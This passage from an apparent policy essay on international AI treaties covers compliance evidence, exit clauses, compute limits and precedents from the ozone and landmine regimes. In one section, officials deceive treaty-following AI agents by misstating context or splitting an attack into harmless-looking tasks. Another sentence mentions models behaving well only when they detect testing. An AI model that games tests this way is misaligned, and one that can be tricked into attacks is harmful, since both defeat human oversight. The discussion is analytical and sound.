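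The review doesn't show that all the other treaties were ineffective. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and tariffs, the researchers converted every result to a common statistical score. That score depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data, so a modest but real effect in a small study can look like no effect. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may not have been studied rigorously.

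Their most surprising finding is that the studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them. But almost every country has joined this convention, so researchers have hardly any non-members to use for comparison, and it would be rash to conclude that the convention caused the harm.

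Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signature found larger effects than studies that measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this is because negotiating and signing a treaty changes what officials regard as normal. If so, the AI convention may already have had some effect, despite having only one ratification. But selection could also explain the finding, since governments may sign when they are already changing course, as they did with Article VIII.

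The same doubt applies to enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in agreements they already expect to keep. The penalties would then appear to cause compliance that the governments had intended anyway. Even so, the review is hard to reconcile with the idea that a promise alone usually changes much.

### Binding and non-binding texts compared

The treaties in that review were all binding, so it can't show whether a non-binding text would have done better or worse. Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, tested this using data from 1990 to 2007 on European rivers that cross borders, some with binding agreements, some with non-binding ones and some with none. An upstream country has little reason to clean up such a river, because its neighbour suffers most of the pollution.

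Köppel and Sprinz measured water quality, which is a much better test than counting new laws. Water was cleaner under binding agreements than under non-binding ones, and cleanest under binding agreements that were also precise and gave outside bodies a role in monitoring or settling disputes.

The result is a little less certain than it sounds, because the measure of precision combines how clearly an agreement is worded with how much it requires. Some of the apparent benefit of precise wording may therefore come from stronger requirements. Countries that cared more about a river may also have been more willing to sign a binding agreement about it.

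Earlier research on environmental agreements was divided. Köppel and Sprinz cite one project that found only marginally better compliance with binding rules and better problem-solving with non-binding ones. Several case studies also found non-binding texts at least as effective. One possible reason is that governments promise more when nobody can sue them. Bodansky writes in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* that making an agreement binding can keep states out or lead them to promise less, and that precision and transparency can also make a significant difference. A non-binding text with an ambitious target could then achieve more than a cautious treaty, even if states comply with it less fully.

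A non-binding text on health workers had much less success. The World Health Organization's code of practice asks rich countries to restrain their recruitment of doctors and nurses from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that researchers questioned informed people in four high-income countries eleven months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most said it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. The paper explains this by drawing on earlier work, which found that such agreements succeed only if they suit governments' interests, include some way to promote compliance or penalise breaches, and have well-funded groups pressing for them.

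AI texts vary on these points. A promise to share warnings about escaped AI agents is in most governments' interests, so it has a better chance of working without legal force. A promise to slow down a country's own AI companies looks much more like the recruitment code, because the government that keeps it bears the losses while other countries get much of the benefit.

Researchers would struggle to repeat the river study for AI. A station at the border can measure what a river carries from one country to the next, and everyone can see the result, but there is no similar measure of how much danger a country's AI companies create for its neighbours.

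### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Governments may also keep a non-binding promise because they fear criticism at home. The Paris climate agreement relies heavily on this fear because it has no penalties for missing a target. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 percent. They randomly varied whether the government kept the promise, whether foreign countries criticised it and how it responded. Participants then said whether they approved of the government's actions.

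Foreign criticism increased support for compliance, but mainly when the government had made some progress and fallen short. It had little effect when the government kept its promise in full, or when it did nothing, probably because people already disapproved. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries. Democrats and independents responded to it more than Republicans did. If the government apologised and promised to do better, the criticism lost much, but not all, of its force.

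Criticism works poorly on a government that has complied fully with an agreement. This is a serious problem for weak AI agreements, because a vague text lets almost any government claim full compliance, and foreign critics can't point to a shortfall. If the text instead set a target of 25 percent, everyone could see that 15 percent was too little.

A promise can also raise public support for action before anyone breaks it. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), Tingley and Tomz found much higher American support for policies to control emissions in scenarios where the government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though countries set their own non-binding goals. An AI declaration might likewise help a minister win support for a domestic safety law. However, both experiments used hypothetical situations, and respondents gave up nothing by expressing approval.

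Criticism that works through voters would have less force in China. Trade measures are one alternative, but governments disagree about them. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to see trade measures tied to climate performance as legitimate. Other countries saw them as more of a threat to cooperation.

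### What AI companies did after promising

The evidence on voluntary AI promises comes from companies rather than states. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to accept eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined in 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do.

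Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if the company had published enough evidence. Companies scored 53 percent on average.

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
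| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Average of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Average of the eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper gives 23 percent in one place, but its individual scores average 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

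All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The 92 percent average for labelling AI-made images and sound is misleading because companies that made no such products received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. The 53 percent is therefore best read as the share of the promises an outsider could confirm.

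The commitments' vague wording made the companies hard to score. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on only 76 percent of the answers before they discussed the rest. One commitment was to "empower" trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what that meant.

Selection is a problem here as well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored higher than later ones because their business practices already fitted the commitments. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence, so lack of time doesn't explain the gap well. The study didn't compare signatories with similar companies that made no promise, so it can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

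At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies made further promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These centre on safety frameworks, in which each company explains how it will manage severe risks. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether managers follow it when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Company promises are imperfect evidence of how states will behave. A company that makes a promise to the White House is dealing with its own government, which can pass a law, open an investigation or buy from someone else. No authority has that power over the United States or China. This is a reason to expect states to keep vague promises less reliably than companies do.

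Unlike companies, states can make their restraint conditional. If Apple neglects the security of its weights, OpenAI doesn't benefit from neglecting its own. But if China breaks a limit on training, the United States can abandon the limit too, and that threat may deter China. Companies' record of keeping promises therefore can't be used to predict how well states would keep a reciprocal deal. It is more useful as a warning about drafting, because outsiders can't tell who has kept a promise that is too vague to score.

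### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

AI itself might make some promises easier to believe. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey their instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. The proposal covers agents that governments deploy, for example in intelligence, logistics or military planning, but not agents deployed by private companies.

Suppose several states agree not to attack each other's power grids with software, and each sets up its AI agents to check tasks against the treaty before acting. An official then orders an agent to disable a neighbour's grid, and the agent refuses. In the repeated game, cheating is unattractive because the other state will eventually find out and respond. Here the state's own agent blocks the violation, so slow detection matters less. Other states might also need less access to secret operations, because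 they could check how the agents work instead of watching everything they do.

The hardest part of the arrangement is for a government to convince its rivals that it has shown them every agent it uses. It could show inspectors an obedient agent and keep an unrestricted copy elsewhere, or give the forbidden task to human hackers. Unless the other states can rule this out, the arrangement rests only on the government's promise.

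Officials could also deceive the agent by telling it that the grid belongs to their own country and that the work is a security test, or by dividing an attack among ten agents so that each sees a harmless task. An agent that refused every suspicious request would avoid some of these tricks, but it would also refuse legitimate defensive work, which few armies would accept.

*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to decide what a treaty means. AI agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or states could write special rules and set up a body to settle disputes. Lawyers from different countries often read the same clause differently, and a government could train its agents to prefer the reading that suits it. The law is also unsettled on when a state is responsible for what its agent does. The paper favours treating the agent's actions as the state's own.

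Treaty-following AI agents would do little for rules on training, because a company can train a dangerous model without any government AI agent taking part. They would also add almost nothing to the vague texts governments have signed so far, because an agent bound to take "appropriate measures" would rarely have to refuse an order.

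## How agreements end, decay or grow stronger

A government that has kept an agreement for years may still withdraw as the treaty allows, often after an election brings in a leader who dislikes the agreement. It may also formally remain a member while its officials stop doing the required work. Or members may keep obeying a rule that technology has made useless, such as a limit on training computation that developers no longer need to exceed. A few agreements have instead become much stricter over time, as people who recommend a weak AI agreement as a first step hope it will.

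### The law on leaving

A government can drop a non-binding text whenever it likes. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every other party consents.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state that relies on either exception must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers still disagree about which kinds of treaty imply such a right, and states have sometimes left anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause. It returned the next year, and UN members agreed to treat its absence as a pause rather than a withdrawal.

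Article 62 lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Helfer (2005) reports in *Exiting Treaties* that no state had ever won a court case with this argument. Hungary tried it in 1997 to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, pointing partly to new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice did not accept that such developments were completely unforeseen.

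An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, because everybody expects AI to change quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But if the drafters had discussed that danger or written a clause about it, a court could hardly call it unforeseen.

### What an exit clause gains and costs

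Most drafters avoid these arguments by writing an exit clause, and the clauses vary widely. Huikuri (2023) points out that a member may leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. The Energy Charter Treaty keeps protecting existing foreign investments in a country for twenty years after it leaves.

An exit clause works like insurance, by limiting what a government loses if a treaty turns out badly. Suppose a government thinks an AI treaty is equally likely to turn out well or badly over ten years. It would gain 3 units a year from a good treaty and lose 5 a year from a bad one. If it can never leave, it faces an even chance of +30 or −50, which averages −10, so it stays out. Now suppose it will know after one year how the treaty has turned out, and can then leave with one year's notice. It would lose only 10 from a bad treaty, so the average rises to +10 and it joins. In this example,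 the government would join with any notice period shorter than five years.

The same clause makes the treaty less durable, because there is an even chance that this member will leave within two years. Helfer argues that when members expect departures, they invest less in complying. Some may also threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. A government might well hesitate to move its AI chips to inspected sites if a rival could be free of all limits within months.

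A long notice period for withdrawal may protect a state from sudden opportunism by other members while still letting it withdraw if others leave or conditions change. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out this theory for environmental treaties.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines the clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that 60 percent of the sample had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements had none. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) reports a later finding by Koremenos that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties with an enforcement problem.

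States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 3.5 percent of the treaties concluded in that period had lost a member. Some withdrawals were routine, as when a state left an old labour convention because it had joined the replacement.

Those averages are a poor guide to a deep AI treaty, which would burden its members far more than a labour convention does. Suppose such a treaty would collapse if either the United States or China left, and each had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year. The treaty would have a 60 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 5 percent chance of lasting thirty. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a halt to the most advanced AI might have to last for decades.

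### The United States and the Paris Agreement

President Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the country would leave. But the agreement barred withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's notice, so the United States remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won and brought the country back in on 19 February 2021, 107 days after it had left.

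The exit clause delayed the legal departure by more than three years. Trump said on the day of his announcement that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement, so the clause did not keep American policy in place. The delay mattered mainly because it lasted until voters had a chance to replace him.

The second departure was faster because the three-year bar had expired. Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the United States was out in January 2026. That month he also ordered officials to leave the 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was made. Under the Paris Agreement, a state that leaves the convention leaves Paris too. This could make the exit harder to undo, because a future president could rejoin Paris with a letter only if the United States belonged to the convention. Lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would take another two-thirds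 vote in the Senate.

American law makes treaties much easier to leave than to join. On the usual view, a president can withdraw without asking Congress, even from a treaty that needed 67 senators' votes to join. Some other countries are stricter. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but a South African court ruled that parliament had to approve first, and the government cancelled the notice in 2017. A binding AI treaty would therefore be less protected against withdrawal in the United States, where protection would matter most, than in some other countries.

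### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines lost no members for over a quarter of a century, and its parties destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. After Russia, which had never joined, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of the states that border Russia decided to leave the treaty because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

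Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. The treaty requires a state to explain its reasons and wait six months before leaving. Parliaments also had to vote, but this was hardly an obstacle. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The Baltic states left about nine months after their defence ministers recommended it, and Poland left after about eleven.

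The treaty has a stricter rule for a country at war, whose withdrawal cannot take effect until the fighting ends, so Ukraine could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention can justify suspension as well as withdrawal after an unforeseen change in circumstances, but it is hard to call war unforeseen when the treaty has a clause about it. The rule kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not stop it from using mines.

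Because the agreements were legally binding, all of these exits took months or years longer and governments had to announce them, but governments that had firmly decided to leave still left. The landmine case is the more worrying precedent for AI, because the members left when a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty changed their view of what they could safely give up. An AI agreement without China or the United States would face the same pressure from the start.

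### Neglect and limits that go out of date

Governments often stop carrying out an agreement without leaving it. The Paris Agreement requires its members to submit new climate plans every five years, but nobody can penalise those that don't. Finke notes that the latest plans were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September. Many of the others were late rather than defiant, since more than a hundred parties had submitted plans by the end of November's climate conference.

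A non-binding text is even easier to neglect. The United States signed the declaration of the first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, and has never needed to withdraw from it, because a new government can just ignore it. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which was less than fifteen months old. The order had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

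Better algorithms can also make a limit on computation less effective, even if every government obeys it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the table shows how much computation developers would have needed when the limit began to match the best model they could later build within it.

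| Time since the limit began | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| 7 years | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 10³¹ |

At the slower rate, the treaty would allow about 240 times as much after five years as it did on the first day, even if its text stayed the same. To keep the restraint constant, members would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a treaty, since researchers could no longer test ideas in very large training runs. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which tends to speed up efficiency gains.

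Experts disagree on where to set the initial threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One of these proposals would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

### Finke's five-year limit

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks how states should eventually relax or end a limit on the computation used to train AI. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have signed but some less capable states have not. Finke looks to earlier treaties for guidance.

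| Treaty | Duration | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, which many states do not recognise |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | No withdrawals |
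| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | Twelve months | No withdrawals, and no nuclear-armed members |
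| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | One year, after the first three | The United States left twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone | Unlimited | One year, after the first four | No withdrawals |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X sets it at three.) These treaties mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none sets out what would have to happen for its limits to become unnecessary.

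Finke recommends a fixed term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it expire. A party could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

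Postponing the conditions makes sense because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Finke describes a test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. They sometimes succeeded, but nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When a public challenge opened the system to anyone, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that raised its limit after the first result would have raised it too early.

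The weak point is disagreement between the parties. A state that regretted signing could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse the extension and be free of the limit. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting this could spend the last year buying chips and preparing for much larger training runs. If the limit instead stayed in force until the parties agreed to raise it, cautious states would have the advantage, but fewer governments would sign.

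### Whether four months' notice is right

Finke derives the notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. If a state outside the treaty gets enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building, members need to be free of the treaty before that state can pull ahead of them. According to Epoch AI figures that Finke cites, the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site would take twelve.

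Suppose the outsider needs four months for construction and three for training, so its model is ready in month 7. A member that detects the construction in month 2 and gives four months' notice at once is free of the treaty in month 6 and has a new model in month 9. If the outsider's model only matches the treaty's limit, the member never falls behind. If the outsider trains a bigger one, the member is behind for two months. Four months is therefore about the longest notice period that works against a very fast builder, and it works only if members detect the construction quickly. Against a builder that takes a year, members could accept a much longer notice period.

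Four months' notice is well within the range of the arms treaties in the table above. It is shorter than most of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, at the 28th percentile. That ranking doesn't mean much because most of those agreements have only two parties, so the arms treaties are a better comparison.

This reasoning covers only one motive for leaving. A member might also leave because it thinks it can win the race, and a short notice period would help it do so. Finke puts the average American lead over China at about seven months. If a member had secretly planned its exit for a year, it could have chips, data and code ready on the day the notice expired, and four months might be too short for its rivals to catch up. Short notice makes a lawful but opportunistic exit worthwhile for much the same reason that slow detection makes cheating worthwhile in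 the repeated game. Koremenos's finding about enforcement problems also suggests that drafters would normally choose a longer notice period for a treaty like this.

Drafters could require a year's notice of withdrawal, but only four months' if inspectors or several members' intelligence services confirmed that an outsider was building a large data centre. Members would argue about the evidence, but satellites can photograph the building. If construction became faster, the emergency period would be shorter still. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, which is another reason to bring every capable state into the agreement at the start.

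### Why the ozone treaties grew stronger

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is the best example in favor of starting with a weak agreement. Its members promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but accepted no limits on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A 2016 amendment extended the protocol to HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to warm the climate.

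This was easier because the protocol has an unusual rule that lets members tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a decision that binds every member after six months, with no new ratification. Covering a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment. Members aim for consensus on these decisions but can fall back on a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing members. The rule is a working precedent for a limit on training computation that members could lower every year. Parliaments accepted this rule for refrigerants, though they might be more reluctant with a technology that armies want.

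Climate talks also began with a framework convention, in 1992, in which rich countries agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries only. A few months before it was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that left out developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, fell far behind its target and left in 2012. A second round of Kyoto targets, for 2013 to 2020, did not enter into force until the last day of 2020.

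In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments largely gave up on binding targets and let each country set its own. Projected warming has fallen since then, partly because solar panels and batteries became cheap, but global emissions have not yet begun a sustained decline.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| From framework to first binding limits | 2 years | 5 years |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses within a few years | Costly or missing for most uses until the 2010s |
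| Trade measures | Members may not trade the chemicals with outsiders | None in the treaties |
| Cost of cuts | Small for most economies | Large, because cuts affect nearly all energy use |
| Key states | A few large producers, all of which joined | The United States stayed out of Kyoto, and China and India had no targets in it |

The ozone framework probably helped by giving officials a forum and a habit of discussing the science together. It can't have been the main cause of what followed, since the climate framework did the same, and the ozone framework wasn't in force when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The big difference between ozone and climate was that cutting CFCs was cheap and staying out of the protocol was expensive. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 because it expected to sell the replacements. Downs and colleagues pointed out that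 most of the early cuts came before states had ratified.

As with ozone, only a few states matter to an agreement on AI, and members could cut off outsiders, in this case by refusing to sell them advanced chips. But the costs look much more like those of climate policy, and the most capable general models have no close substitute. Narrower systems, built for tasks such as designing medicines, could replace them for some uses. AI also offers a country the prospect of a decisive military advantage, which neither CFCs nor coal did.

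Finke argues that ozone loss was slow and roughly steady, so governments had time to spend two years on research before limiting anything, whereas AI is developing much faster. Finke's plan therefore applies limits from the first day and leaves only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

### Whether to begin with a weak AI agreement

Supporters of a weak first agreement expect it to produce the information, trust and political support that a strong one would need. Governments can't limit training until they know who owns the necessary chips. Officials who have exchanged incident reports for a few years will know whom to contact and trust. The reports may also reveal dangers that persuade reluctant politicians to support a stronger agreement. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect declarations and shared norms to prepare the way for firmer agreements. The nuclear powers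 also proceeded step by step, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972.

Opponents reply that a weak agreement uses up time and goodwill. A minister who has signed one can tell parliament that the problem is being dealt with. Diplomats will spend years on it, and campaigners who could have demanded more will be busy defending it. These objections matter most to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. The Kyoto Protocol's limits became binding thirteen years after states adopted the climate framework. On that timetable, an AI framework adopted in 2027 would lead to binding limits in 2040.

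There is little direct evidence on whether mild rules lead to strict ones. Psychologists have tested whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed those experiments in 1983 and found a weak effect that sometimes ran in the opposite direction. The experiments tested individuals, and a legislature may behave differently. When strict rules follow mild ones, it is hard to tell whether the mild rules helped or growing public concern produced both.

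Much of this dispute is about domestic regulation, where the case for accepting weak rules is stronger. A campaign group loses little by endorsing a mild safety bill if no stricter bill is competing with it. Treaty proposals, however, all compete for the time of a small number of officials and for a few meetings between leaders each year. An AI agreement between the United States and China would almost certainly displace another they might have discussed.

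The content of a weak agreement probably matters more than its weakness. A register of large chip purchases would be useful to later inspectors, and protection for company staff who report dangers would help any regulator. Advance notice of large training runs is much less useful unless somebody has the power to stop one. Safety tests can mislead if a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. A general statement of principles gives later negotiators almost nothing to build on.

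### Starting talks before anyone has a text

A related argument is that governments should begin negotiating a strong treaty now, even though nobody knows exactly what it should say. Trade negotiations often start this way. Two countries agree that they want more trade, learn each other's limits during the talks, and work out the rules last. Unsettled technical details are therefore a poor objection to an AI treaty. So is the claim that China would never accept some particular clause, because nobody has yet found out what China would accept in return for concessions elsewhere.

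This argument supports early talks, not a weak result, and it depends on governments sharing a clear aim. The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement shows what can happen without one. Governments decided to negotiate it in 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, but some mainly wanted fairer access to vaccines and others wanted earlier warning of outbreaks. The text they adopted in May 2025 confirms that the organisation cannot order any country to change its laws and leaves the rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later.

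The nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war. It is much less clear whether the United States and China have a comparable aim for AI. Both say that humans should stay in control of it, but Trump has also said that he won't slow down.

Drafters can reduce the risk that an agreement gets stuck at its first stage. Scholefield and colleagues report that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend a framework convention on AI that lists the later protocols from the start, sets a deadline for negotiating each, and establishes the means of verification immediately. Governments miss deadlines, but a set date makes the delay visible.

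Another approach is to start with a few committed states and a demanding text. Helfer cites an argument by George Downs and others that groups which start small and admit less willing states later can reach deeper cooperation than those which include everyone at first and then try to tighten the rules. The European Union grew roughly this way. The founders of an AI agreement would have to include the United States and China, which are not the most willing states.

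### A treaty with conditional duties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require little of states at first and much more if the danger proved real. Public AI safety institutes would periodically examine every model above a set threshold of computation during its training. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The rules would ideally cover military and civilian models in both the public and private sectors. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing their customers used.

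This design could be easier to ratify than a ban because governments don't have to agree on how serious the risks are before they sign. A senator who thinks the risks are exaggerated can vote for it expecting that no institute will ever order a pause, and a worried senator can vote for it expecting that one will. The institutes could also revise the threshold without an amendment.

All of this depends on a judgement that experts can't yet make reliably. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word their questions can alter a model's results considerably. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner to make a weapon. A government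 that disliked a finding would therefore have plenty of grounds for disputing it.

Each institute also belongs to a government. Security rules may allow only the American institute to examine an American model in depth, so the United States would largely decide whether its own companies had to stop. A new administration could replace the institute's leaders or change its purpose. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025, dropping the word "safety". International inspectors could reduce this problem. Scholefield and colleagues suggest using them to limit suspicion between states, but leave states responsible for ordering a pause.

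A conditional treaty would also need a carefully written exit clause. Complying would be hardest for a state when an institute ordered a pause, and if the treaty required only three or four months' notice, the state could begin withdrawing as soon as it expected the order. Drafters could adapt the landmine treaty's wartime rule so that no withdrawal takes effect while a pause is in force. Ukraine's suspension suggests that a government that felt threatened enough would ignore the rule, but it would have to do so openly, so the other members would know that the limits no longer held.
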